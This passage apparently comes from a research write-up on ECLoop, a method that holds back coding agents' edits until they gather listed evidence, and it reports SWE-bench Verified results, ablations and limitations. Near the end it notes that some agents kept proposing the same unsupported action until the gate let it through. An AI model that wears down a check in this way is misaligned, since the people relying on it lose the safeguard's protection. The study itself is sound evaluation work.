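The agent can read, search and run diagnostic commands freely throughout. Xu and colleagues tested ECLoop on the 500 programming issues in SWE-bench Verified, with two models and two agent programs:

| Model and agent program | Solved without ECLoop | Solved with ECLoop | Issues gained | Issues lost | Change in tokens |
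| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini, mini-swe-agent | 56.2% | 68.0% | 68 | 9 | −12.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, mini-swe-agent | 75.8% | 80.6% | 33 | 9 | −6.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, Codex CLI | 40.4% | 50.8% | 68 | 16 | −5.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, Codex CLI | 74.8% | 79.8% | 35 | 10 | −1.4% |

These gains are unusually clear because the agents solved more issues and used fewer tokens, even counting the call that writes the conditions. The stronger model gained fewer points, but it also had fewer failures left to fix. ECLoop reduced the number of unsolved issues by 17% to 27%, with no consistent advantage for the weaker model. Neither model was among the strongest of late 2026, so it is still unknown how much ECLoop would help those.

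The timing of the intervention appears to matter. When the agents instead reviewed and revised their finished patches up to three times, their success rates fell by 1.4 and 1.8 points. By then, the agents had already committed to an approach, and the review gave them no new outside evidence.

On a sample of 100 issues, GPT-5-mini solved 68 with the full ECLoop system. It solved 58 when ECLoop listed the missing evidence but did not hold back edits, and 63 when ECLoop held back edits without keeping the list. Replacing the structured conditions with a prose summary also reduced the total to 58. The exact differences are uncertain with so few issues, but they suggest that listing missing evidence is more effective when the system also holds back edits.

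With mini-swe-agent, the few lost issues came from agents that kept proposing the same unsupported action until ECLoop let it through. ECLoop can also hold an agent to the wrong conditions. The same model writes the conditions and does the work, so it may overlook the same thing both times, and a vague report gives it less information. An agent can also open a file without understanding it. If a condition sent the agent to the code that stores late readings, the agent would have the evidence against the gap program's assumption in its context but could still keep the assumption.
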